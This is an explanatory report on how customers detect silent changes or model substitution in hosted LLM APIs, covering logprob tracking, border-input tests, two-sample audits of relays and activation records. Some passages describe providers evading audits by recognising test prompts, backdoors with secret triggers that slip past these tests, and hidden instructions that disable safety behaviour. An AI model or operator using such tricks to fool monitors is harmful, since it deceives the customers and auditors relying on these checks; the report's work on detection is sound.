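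A notice that a model's numerical precision has changed reveals much less. It might still embarrass a provider that was cutting costs, but that is not a good reason to keep customers uninformed. Together AI's disclosures suggest that publishing precision is practical, although the company had little to keep secret about gpt-oss-120b because the model's weights are already public.

The need for quick safety fixes is a good argument against compulsory advance notice. Had OpenAI been obliged to wait six months before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, users would have been stuck with it until October. It is a poor argument against notice afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall propose a scheme that would let providers act first and report within a fixed period:

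- A large change in the model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the router would require an entry in a disclosure log.

They expect providers to object to the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. They also admit that a provider might tune its model to do well on the reference prompts while its other answers drifted. To prevent this, they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some private. They answer the objection that rapid technical progress makes such rules unworkable by citing aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, which already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI poses the same risks.

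Customers could also receive so many notices that they ignored them. This is a concern for prompts and routing, which a provider may adjust often, but less so for infrastructure, since OpenAI says its configuration changes only a few times a year. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them so that users can check their own applications. A machine-readable log would make frequent notices manageable, because the insurer could rerun its tests automatically after each entry. Only two of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* offered such a log.

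On balance, the case for publishing the date and type of every change is strong. This would reveal little that providers want to keep secret and would not delay urgent fixes. It is harder to decide whether they should also publish their training data, but doing so would not help the insurer work out why its summaries changed last Tuesday.

### Records for research on hosted models

Scientists who use hosted models have the same problem as the insurer, because they may be unable to reproduce a published result once the model changes. They also often leave the exact model snapshot out of their papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found it missing from 86% of the mentions of closed models in the research papers it examined.

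*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that the conference require a small "drift-audit" package with any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model. The package would contain a few test prompts, a machine-readable record of the model and settings used, and a script for repeating the tests. The tests would check properties that should stay the same from run to run, such as whether the model follows a required format, calls the right tool, or refuses a forbidden request. Anyone could later run the script at limited cost to see whether the model still behaved as it had for the original researchers.

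*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), for example, had to exclude a repeat experiment because requests for deepseek-v4-flash had begun going to a newer model, a change it recorded on 19 September. The paper calls the switch silent, although DeepSeek had announced it on 10 September and the model name in the API's responses had changed. A script that checked that name would have caught the switch immediately. The package also needs test prompts, because such a script would miss a change that left the name the same.

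The package can show that a model has changed, but it can't restore the old version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers use models with downloadable weights where possible. It would let reviewers reject papers that rely on closed models unless the papers justify the choice and address the risks. That seems right for studies that could use any capable model, but it would be too strict for a study of how a particular commercial chatbot treats its users.

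*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar routine for businesses. A company would write down what its application needs from the model, group its tests by type of risk, and set a minimum score for each group instead of relying on an average. The insurer could do this with a set of invented claims. Checks on format and refusals would be easy to automate, but a summary could pass them and still leave out that the driver was injured.

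## Can a customer detect that a hosted model has changed?

The insurer can look for changes without the provider's help by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. The wording of a summary varies even when the model stays the same, so the insurer has to collect a set of answers from each period and work out whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's answers before a certain date and *Q* the distribution now. The test measures how far apart the two samples are and calculates the p-value, which is how often a gap at least that large would appear if *P* = *Q*. Suppose the insurer submits the same invented claim 20 times in March and 20 times in April, and the summary mentions the repair estimate first in 14 of the March answers and 6 of the April ones. An unchanged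 model would produce a gap at least that large about 2.6% of the time, so the insurer would have reason to suspect a change. If the counts were 14 and 12 instead, the insurer would have almost no reason to suspect one.

The insurer must choose how small a p-value must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. A test can provide strong evidence that a model has changed, but it can't prove that the model has stayed the same. That would require showing that its answers follow the same distribution for every possible prompt, and nobody can send every prompt.

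### Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the inference software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

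Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the software has a 73% chance of picking the first. At temperature 0.1, the chance is 99.995%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the higher score.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why developers who set the temperature to zero may still get different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. The order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at a busy hour than at night. If two tokens have almost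 equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding only partly explains why hosted models give inconsistent answers. A server can repeat a calculation exactly if it receives the same batch again, but a customer's request is processed in a different batch each time. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load as the main reason for the inconsistency. The company found that this affects ordinary processors and Google's TPUs as well as graphics processors.

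Providers can remove the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, did this. A customer could learn much more by simply comparing answers from such an endpoint, but only the provider can turn the feature on.

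The size of the effect depends on the probability the model assigns to each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several chips, batch sizes and models. It was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with one obvious answer will therefore give steady results, but it may also be a poor test for changes, because a small update is unlikely to alter the answer either.

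### Tracking the probabilities

On request, some providers return the logprobs of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20, along with the chosen token. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token, so a probability of 61% has a logprob of about −0.50. Logprobs don't depend on which token the software draws, so they avoid the deliberate randomness and have only the smaller variation from batches and hardware.

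Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a cheap test:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output, and save the logprobs. Repeat this later.
2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves one out, fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
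3. Average each token's logprob separately for the two periods.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the statistic *S*.

In symbols, *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|, where *n* is the number of tokens and *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the earlier and later averages for token *i*. Suppose the responses contain only two tokens. The first token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.62, a difference of 0.12, and the second's goes from −1.20 to −1.06, a difference of 0.14. *S* is then (0.12 + 0.14)/2 = 0.13.

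A permutation test can show whether 0.13 is large relative to the logprobs' normal fluctuations, without assuming how those fluctuations are distributed. If the insurer had ten responses from each period, it would pool all 20, then randomly split them into two groups of ten and recalculate *S*, perhaps 1,000 times. If the model had not changed, the dates would make no difference, and random splits would often give values as high as 0.13. If only three of the 1,000 did, the p-value would be 0.003.

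With logprobs, a customer can detect a change using far fewer requests. In the example, the first token's probability falls from about 61% to 54%. The insurer would need roughly 800 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing that shift from the chosen tokens alone, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The choice of prompt hardly matters. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens and found that the longest did only about 1% better than the prompt "x". They reason that further training or lower precision typically changes all of a model's weights, so the effects show up even in answers to unrelated prompts.

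To measure how small a change the test could detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions get between 1 and 512 steps of extra training on one conversation at a time. Others lose a fraction of their weights or have random noise added. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and mixed their test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server.

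They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares longer answers to 25 prompts. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Yearly cost |
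|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 0.1%, the smallest tested | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | About 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 50% | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall lead in accuracy is modest, but the difference in cost is very large. The yearly costs use OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 and cover one new sample per prompt each hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples from each period, so at that rate the insurer would wait ten hours for a completely new set. Collecting all ten every hour would raise the cost of logprob tracking to only about $1.40 a year.

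### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, researchers got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach, or 23%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

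When two tokens are tied, a very low temperature makes the answer extremely sensitive to small changes in their scores. Suppose tokens A and B have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and an update then puts A ahead by 0.01. At temperature 1, A's share rises only to 50.25%, too little to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%.

Near a tie between A and B, A's probability changes by 1/(4*T*) for each unit of difference in their scores, while the randomness of a fifty-fifty draw stays the same. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to 1/*T*², which grows without limit as the temperature *T* approaches zero. If A leads by a gap Δ, the ratio instead falls toward zero, because B's probability shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/*T*), faster than 1/*T*² grows. The model then gives the same answer before and after a small update. Chauvin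 and colleagues prove that this difference between ties and clear winners holds for almost any small change to a model's weights.

Exact ties would almost never occur with perfectly precise arithmetic, but real endpoints produce many of them. The researchers attribute these ties to rounding and varying conditions on the server. The resulting inconsistency therefore helps B3IT, even though it prevents a simple comparison of answers from working.

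To find border inputs, the software sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three tries miss a quarter of the prompts where two tokens are equally likely, but more tries would waste requests on prompts with one clearly most likely token. The software then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. To check the model later, it samples each border input three more times. In the simplest version of the test, it raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of samples but not the other.

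The researchers derived limits on both kinds of error. If *k* tokens tie equally and nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

where *n*₁ is the number of reference samples and *n*₂ the number of new ones. Each term is an upper limit on the chance that a sample left out one of the tied tokens. For a two-way tie with 50 reference samples, the first term is practically zero. With three new samples, the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, the chance that three tosses of a coin all land the same way.

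The chance of missing a change is at most *p*₁^*n*₁ × *p*₂^*n*₂, where *p*₁ is the share of the old tied top tokens that are still tied for the top, and *p*₂ is the share of the new top tokens that were also on top before. If an update leaves only one of two tied tokens on top, *p*₁ is 1/2 and *p*₂ is 1, so the chance of missing the change is at most (1/2)⁵⁰. The method would almost never miss such a change, but with one prompt it would raise a false alarm in a quarter of its checks.

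Taking ten new samples instead of three would reduce false alarms to about 1 in 500. Spreading the samples over several prompts works better for the same cost, and the final method uses five prompts with three samples each. It also replaces the yes-or-no rule with the distance between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the prompts. If an even two-way tie collapses to one token, that prompt's distance is 0.5. If the model hasn't changed, all five prompts would appear to collapse together about once in 1,000 checks, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

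On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing at its best settings reached 0.88 at $67 a year. In the hardest training case, where the model had received one extra training step, B3IT scored 0.87.

### What the tests found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint watched for a year, or two for six months each.

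| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
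| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The total probably leaves out many small changes. The researchers had no list of real changes to check their results against, so they set a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 samples with the previous day's and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.13 in the worked example would not have counted, no matter how small its p-value was.

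At the average rate for all providers, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, so its zero is unlikely to be luck. The result suggests that OpenAI made no large changes to these endpoints, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. The zeros for Hyperbolic and DeepSeek are much weaker evidence because the researchers watched those endpoints only briefly.

Buying the same model from another company may bring different risks. One of the two changes on Azure affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, although customers may simply have moved to a newer version under that undated name.

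Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Published weights therefore don't guarantee a stable service, even though a host can keep serving the same file. But most of the changes would have affected open-weight models even if open and closed models changed equally often, because hosts that mainly serve open-weight models accounted for about 150 of the 189 endpoints.

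The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies do not confirm the suspected changes, and they give customers little reason to expect an explanation. At least one alarm may have come from a harmless change. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text.

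The B3IT trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm in those 1,219 checks, so Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule, which works out to 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is almost three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules.

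The four-day rule excluded anything in the first or last four days of the trial. It would also have missed a brief problem such as the faulty instructions that affected Grok for 16 hours in July 2025. The insurer could use a shorter period if it was willing to investigate more false alarms.

A provider's own records confirmed one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. Two more changes, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI had redirected requests for that model a few days earlier, and the researchers suggest that other hosts may have made a similar swap. This is only a guess, since other hosts make their own decisions. The other five changes have no public explanation.

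The Mistral case also shows that redirects depend on what a provider counts as an upgrade. According to its *Deprecations* page, Together AI redirects requests automatically only when the new model is "materially the same model lineage". If capabilities, costs or behaviour differ materially, it treats the replacement as a new model, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". Together AI classed the Mistral replacement as the same lineage, but Chauvin and colleagues call it an entirely different model. The page also lists DeepSeek-V3-0324 as redirecting to DeepSeek-V3.1, but elsewhere says that Together AI removed V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026, so a customer relying on the page could not tell which model, if any, would answer requests for V3-0324.

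*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third monitoring project. Its tool, Stability Monitor, sends a fixed set of prompts and converts each short answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then uses a permutation test to compare the spread of old and new vectors. In December 2025 the tool flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

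Stability Monitor also found large differences between hosts of one model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at almost every check. An endpoint that spreads requests over different kinds of machines might trigger frequent alarms without any update, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such constant variation is hard to distinguish from a series of changes.

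The fixed prompts have a practical advantage over border inputs, which a customer must find separately for each endpoint and may have to replace after a change. But each check takes 800 requests, compared with 15 for B3IT. In controlled trials, the tool detected a new model version, lower numerical precision and different inference software at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

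### Changes large enough to matter

The insurer cares whether the summaries still contain the right facts, and may not want an alarm every time its provider replaces a server. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a test for customers who will accept small changes. The customer chooses a tolerance, ε, and a way to score each answer from 0 to 1. The test then checks for evidence that the distributions of old and new scores differ by more than ε.

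The test also solves the problem that repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the insurer ran an ordinary test every day with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have about a 51% chance of at least one within 14 days, even if the model never changed (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). *Who Drifted* (2026) criticises the common practice of running such a test on a rolling set of recent results, because repeated checks make the stated error rate meaningless.

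Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets on being able to tell the old model's scores from the new model's. After each pair of answers, the gambler's money is multiplied by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

where *b* is the old model's score, *b*′ is the new one's, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier rounds how to bet. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, no betting strategy can expect to make money. The chance that the gambler ever reaches €20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many times the insurer looks. Reaching €20 is therefore the signal for an alarm with a false-alarm risk of 5%.

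Suppose ε is 0.01. If the network can't distinguish the models, φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) are equal and the gambler loses about 1% per round. If the difference between them is always 0.2, the money grows by about 19% per round and passes €20 after 18 rounds. Real scores would vary, so reaching €20 would usually take longer.

In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and scored how toxic its answers were. With no tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of even the mildest alterations within 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. In another, they compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya 23, a multilingual model. They set the tolerance to the difference that a better prompt made to Llama 3's translations. The test detected the switch in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. Aya 23 translated much better,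 so an alarm indicates a difference, and a customer would need to check separately whether the new model is worse.

The insurer could use the same approach to set its own tolerance. It might score each summary by the share of essential facts it contains, such as whether the driver was injured, and measure how much the scores change when an employee slightly rewords the instructions. A larger change after a provider's update would be worth investigating. The insurer would need to save the baseline answers before the update, because it may lose access to the old model afterward.

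Scoring thousands of summaries by hand would be slow, so the insurer might use a second hosted model as the judge. That model can also change without notice, and if it became stricter, an unchanged summariser would look worse. *Who Drifted* suggests keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already scored and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. If its scores on those examples change, the judge has changed.

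### What the tests can miss

Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs, and B3IT works only where the customer can find border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. Success can depend on the host. For the earlier B3IT trial, they found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests.

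Models that reason before answering make both methods harder to use. The first visible word may come only after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which cost money and add variation. If the provider shows the reasoning, B3IT can use the first word of that instead. On Bedrock, the reasoning of two OpenAI open-weight models was not visible, so B3IT could not monitor them.

Providers can also refuse to give very short answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This would raise the cost of hourly logprob sampling from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which customers could still easily afford. A provider could hide changes more effectively by recognising the prompt "x" and always giving it the old answer. Chauvin and colleagues think such a trick would risk more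 damage to the provider's reputation than the change itself. The insurer could make the trick harder by varying its prompts.

Small updates made with LoRA are hard to detect with any of the methods in the TinyChange comparison. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added numbers instead of all the original weights. On a model with half a billion weights, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary training. Longer or more forceful LoRA training would be easier to detect. An attacker's backdoor is more worrying because it changes the answer only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, and a fixed prompt such as "x" would be unlikely to activate one.

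For the same reason, these tests would have missed Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, which applied only to requests about certain kinds of AI development. They would also often miss faults that affect only a small share of requests. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it affected requests at random, ten test requests would have had a 92% chance of all reaching the right servers.

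None of the tests reveals the cause of a change. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model. The insurer might accept the first after a quick check of its summaries but want a full review after the second, and it can't tell from an alarm alone which has happened. An hourly test does narrow down when the change happened. The insurer could then ask its provider what changed on a particular afternoon, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint that the summaries seem worse.

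## Can a customer prove which model is being served?

The tests for changes compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so they would miss a substitution if the provider had served a cheaper model since the insurer's first request. A customer who suspects deliberate substitution needs either a trustworthy copy of the model to compare answers with or evidence about the calculation that produced the endpoint's answers.

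The usual motive for substituting a model would be to save money. A host could charge for a model with 70 billion weights but run one with 8 billion, or round the weights to fewer bits. Relays, which are gateways run by resellers, have even more opportunity to cheat. Encryption protects a request only as far as the relay, which can read it, rewrite it and send it to any model. The relay also controls the model name and token count in the response, so neither is independent evidence of which model ran.

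Asking a model what it is doesn't prove which model is being served. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could give their family name and developer, but reliably answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A relay can also write a false identity into the system prompt. When the researchers used the prompt to identify three models from other companies as Meta's Llama, the models usually claimed to be Llama.

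### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

With an open-weight model, the insurer can download the weights, run them on a machine it controls and use the answers as a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a two-sample test. They measure the distance between the reference and the endpoint as

*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

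Here *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the endpoint, *k* is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match at 20 positions, two endpoint answers match at 22, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 17, so *D* is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

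In trials with known alterations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times each. Their test had a median 77% chance of detecting lower precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a model's output). But it rarely detected a drop in precision from 32 bits to 16, which hosts commonly make.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, serving four Llama models, in summer 2024. They found that 11 gave answers distinguishable from those of Meta's published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of the four on Amazon Bedrock. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this interest in the paper and published their code and data, so others can check the result.

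A failed test doesn't prove that a host swapped the model. A different sampling setting could explain why Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the space was restored, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

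### When the provider tries to hide

A dishonest provider could recognise the 25 Wikipedia fragments and send only those requests to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. They also consider a provider that randomly mixes answers from the genuine model and a substitute, and one that stops returning logprobs. They regard logprobs, where available, as stronger evidence than text.

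Zhu and colleagues designed the Rank-Based Uniformity Test to look like ordinary traffic:

1. Send 100 everyday prompts to the endpoint, once each.
2. Run the reference model 100 times on each prompt.
3. Score every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words come. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank, so an answer made up of the likeliest tokens scores zero.
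4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a number from 0 to 1.

If the models are the same, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 should fall above 0.9. If 40 did, the endpoint would be producing unlikely words far too often. The insurer could use invented claims as prompts, and the provider would have trouble telling them from real ones.

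The researchers scored each test by its average detection rate as the share of substituted answers rose from none to all. Their test scored 0.39 against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.21. Their test scored at least 0.86 against hidden instructions that disabled a model's safety behavior. They did not try it against a provider that knew how the test worked.

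Both tests scored about 0.05 against an 8-bit version of Gemma 2, no better than their false alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also found that Model Equality Testing nearly always missed 8-bit versions of smaller models, even when every answer came from the substitute. The test did better on larger models, but became less likely to detect a substitute as the provider mixed in more genuine answers. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling 8-bit versions from the originals, although in earlier research the same kind of program was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart.

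Gao and colleagues had reported good results in detecting 8-bit models. Zhu and colleagues' results may differ partly because they compared less text, 100 answers of at most 30 tokens rather than 250 answers of 50. Still, the later results suggest that a customer shouldn't count on catching 8-bit rounding from text alone. If rounding can't be detected in hundreds of answers, it probably does little harm to most summaries, but it could still cause rare mistakes that these tests would miss.

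### Auditing relays

Relays mostly attract customers who want closed models. Nobody can download the weights of these models, but an auditor can use the maker's own API as the reference instead.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very cheap way to check which model a relay is serving. Models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor asks the official API five such questions 1,000 times each, then asks the relay each question 50 times and compares the answers.

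Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, while the relay returns 7 in 15 of 50. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.00003. The other four questions might show no difference at all, and averaging could hide the one that did. The researchers therefore combine the five p-values with

*T* = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − *pⱼ*)]

which grows very large when any single *pⱼ* is tiny. They treat p-values below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If the other four are all 0.5, *T* is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005. One revealing question is enough.

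Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, substituting each for every other. In the four cases they examined most closely, the method was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to build the reference. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests a relay sent to a substitute, typically to within about six percentage points when the true share was half.

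The method's weakness is that it also reacts to changed settings. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's model but added instructions, such as to answer in lowercase or in a structured format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time, though a relay might add such instructions for an innocent reason. A dishonest relay could also learn to recognise the five questions. The team tested known models under controlled conditions, so its figures don't show how many relays cheat.

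### What relays have delivered

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", relays that don't disclose where they send requests and often serve countries where the model's maker doesn't sell. These relays appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the relays with LLMmap, a tool that compares answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

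Some of these matches are hard to explain as cost-cutting. One relay's GPT-4o mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 mini matched the more expensive GPT-5. Two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, where a model with 9 billion weights should have done far worse. In a trial with known models, LLMmap raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, but the trial covered only six endpoints. The audit is therefore better at showing that many endpoints differed from the official ones than at identifying the models they ran.

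In the clearest failure, the endpoints passed LLMmap's identity check as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but performed much worse than the official API. The model answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A customer who checked only that the right weights were running would have missed the drop in accuracy.

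Later studies also found discrepancies. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms with questions at the edge of what each model knows, and flagged seven endpoints as inconsistent with their references. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted that idea to test 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, using questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed.

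Seven of the ten relays with below-official prices gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. The shortfalls varied greatly in size. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. Another was flagged for scoring 94% on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 99% for the official API.

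Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag. The researchers don't know how many would have done so by chance, but a relay that passes once needs testing again.

A relay can also avoid detection by substituting a similar model. In simulations, the test always detected the substitution when a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5. When a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, the test detected it only 4% of the time. The detection rate rose to 78% when half of the answers came from Luna.

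Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. They may have inflated the count or added long hidden instructions, which could worsen the answers even if the model was genuine. At least one charged for the extra tokens. At $4 per million input tokens, an extra 60,000 would add 24 cents to each request, or $2,400 a day for the insurer's 10,000 claims. Comparing token counts is therefore a useful check that needs no statistics.

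Four relays also returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's application to run a program or look something up, even though the original request had prohibited them. The insurer's application should enforce such limits itself.

### Checking the calculation

With some help from the provider, a customer can check how a model produced an answer instead of judging the text alone. One method uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between its input and output. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte record. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, so the record stays almost the same on different chips.

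A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the activations with those recorded when the answer was produced. Checking is faster than producing the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. The records for a 300-token summary would take about 2.5 KB.

Using TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. But Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds are too loose to catch small changes such as lower precision. They also point out that a provider could produce an answer some other way and then run the genuine model over it to create a valid record. The savings would be limited, since the provider would still have to run the genuine model once over every answer.

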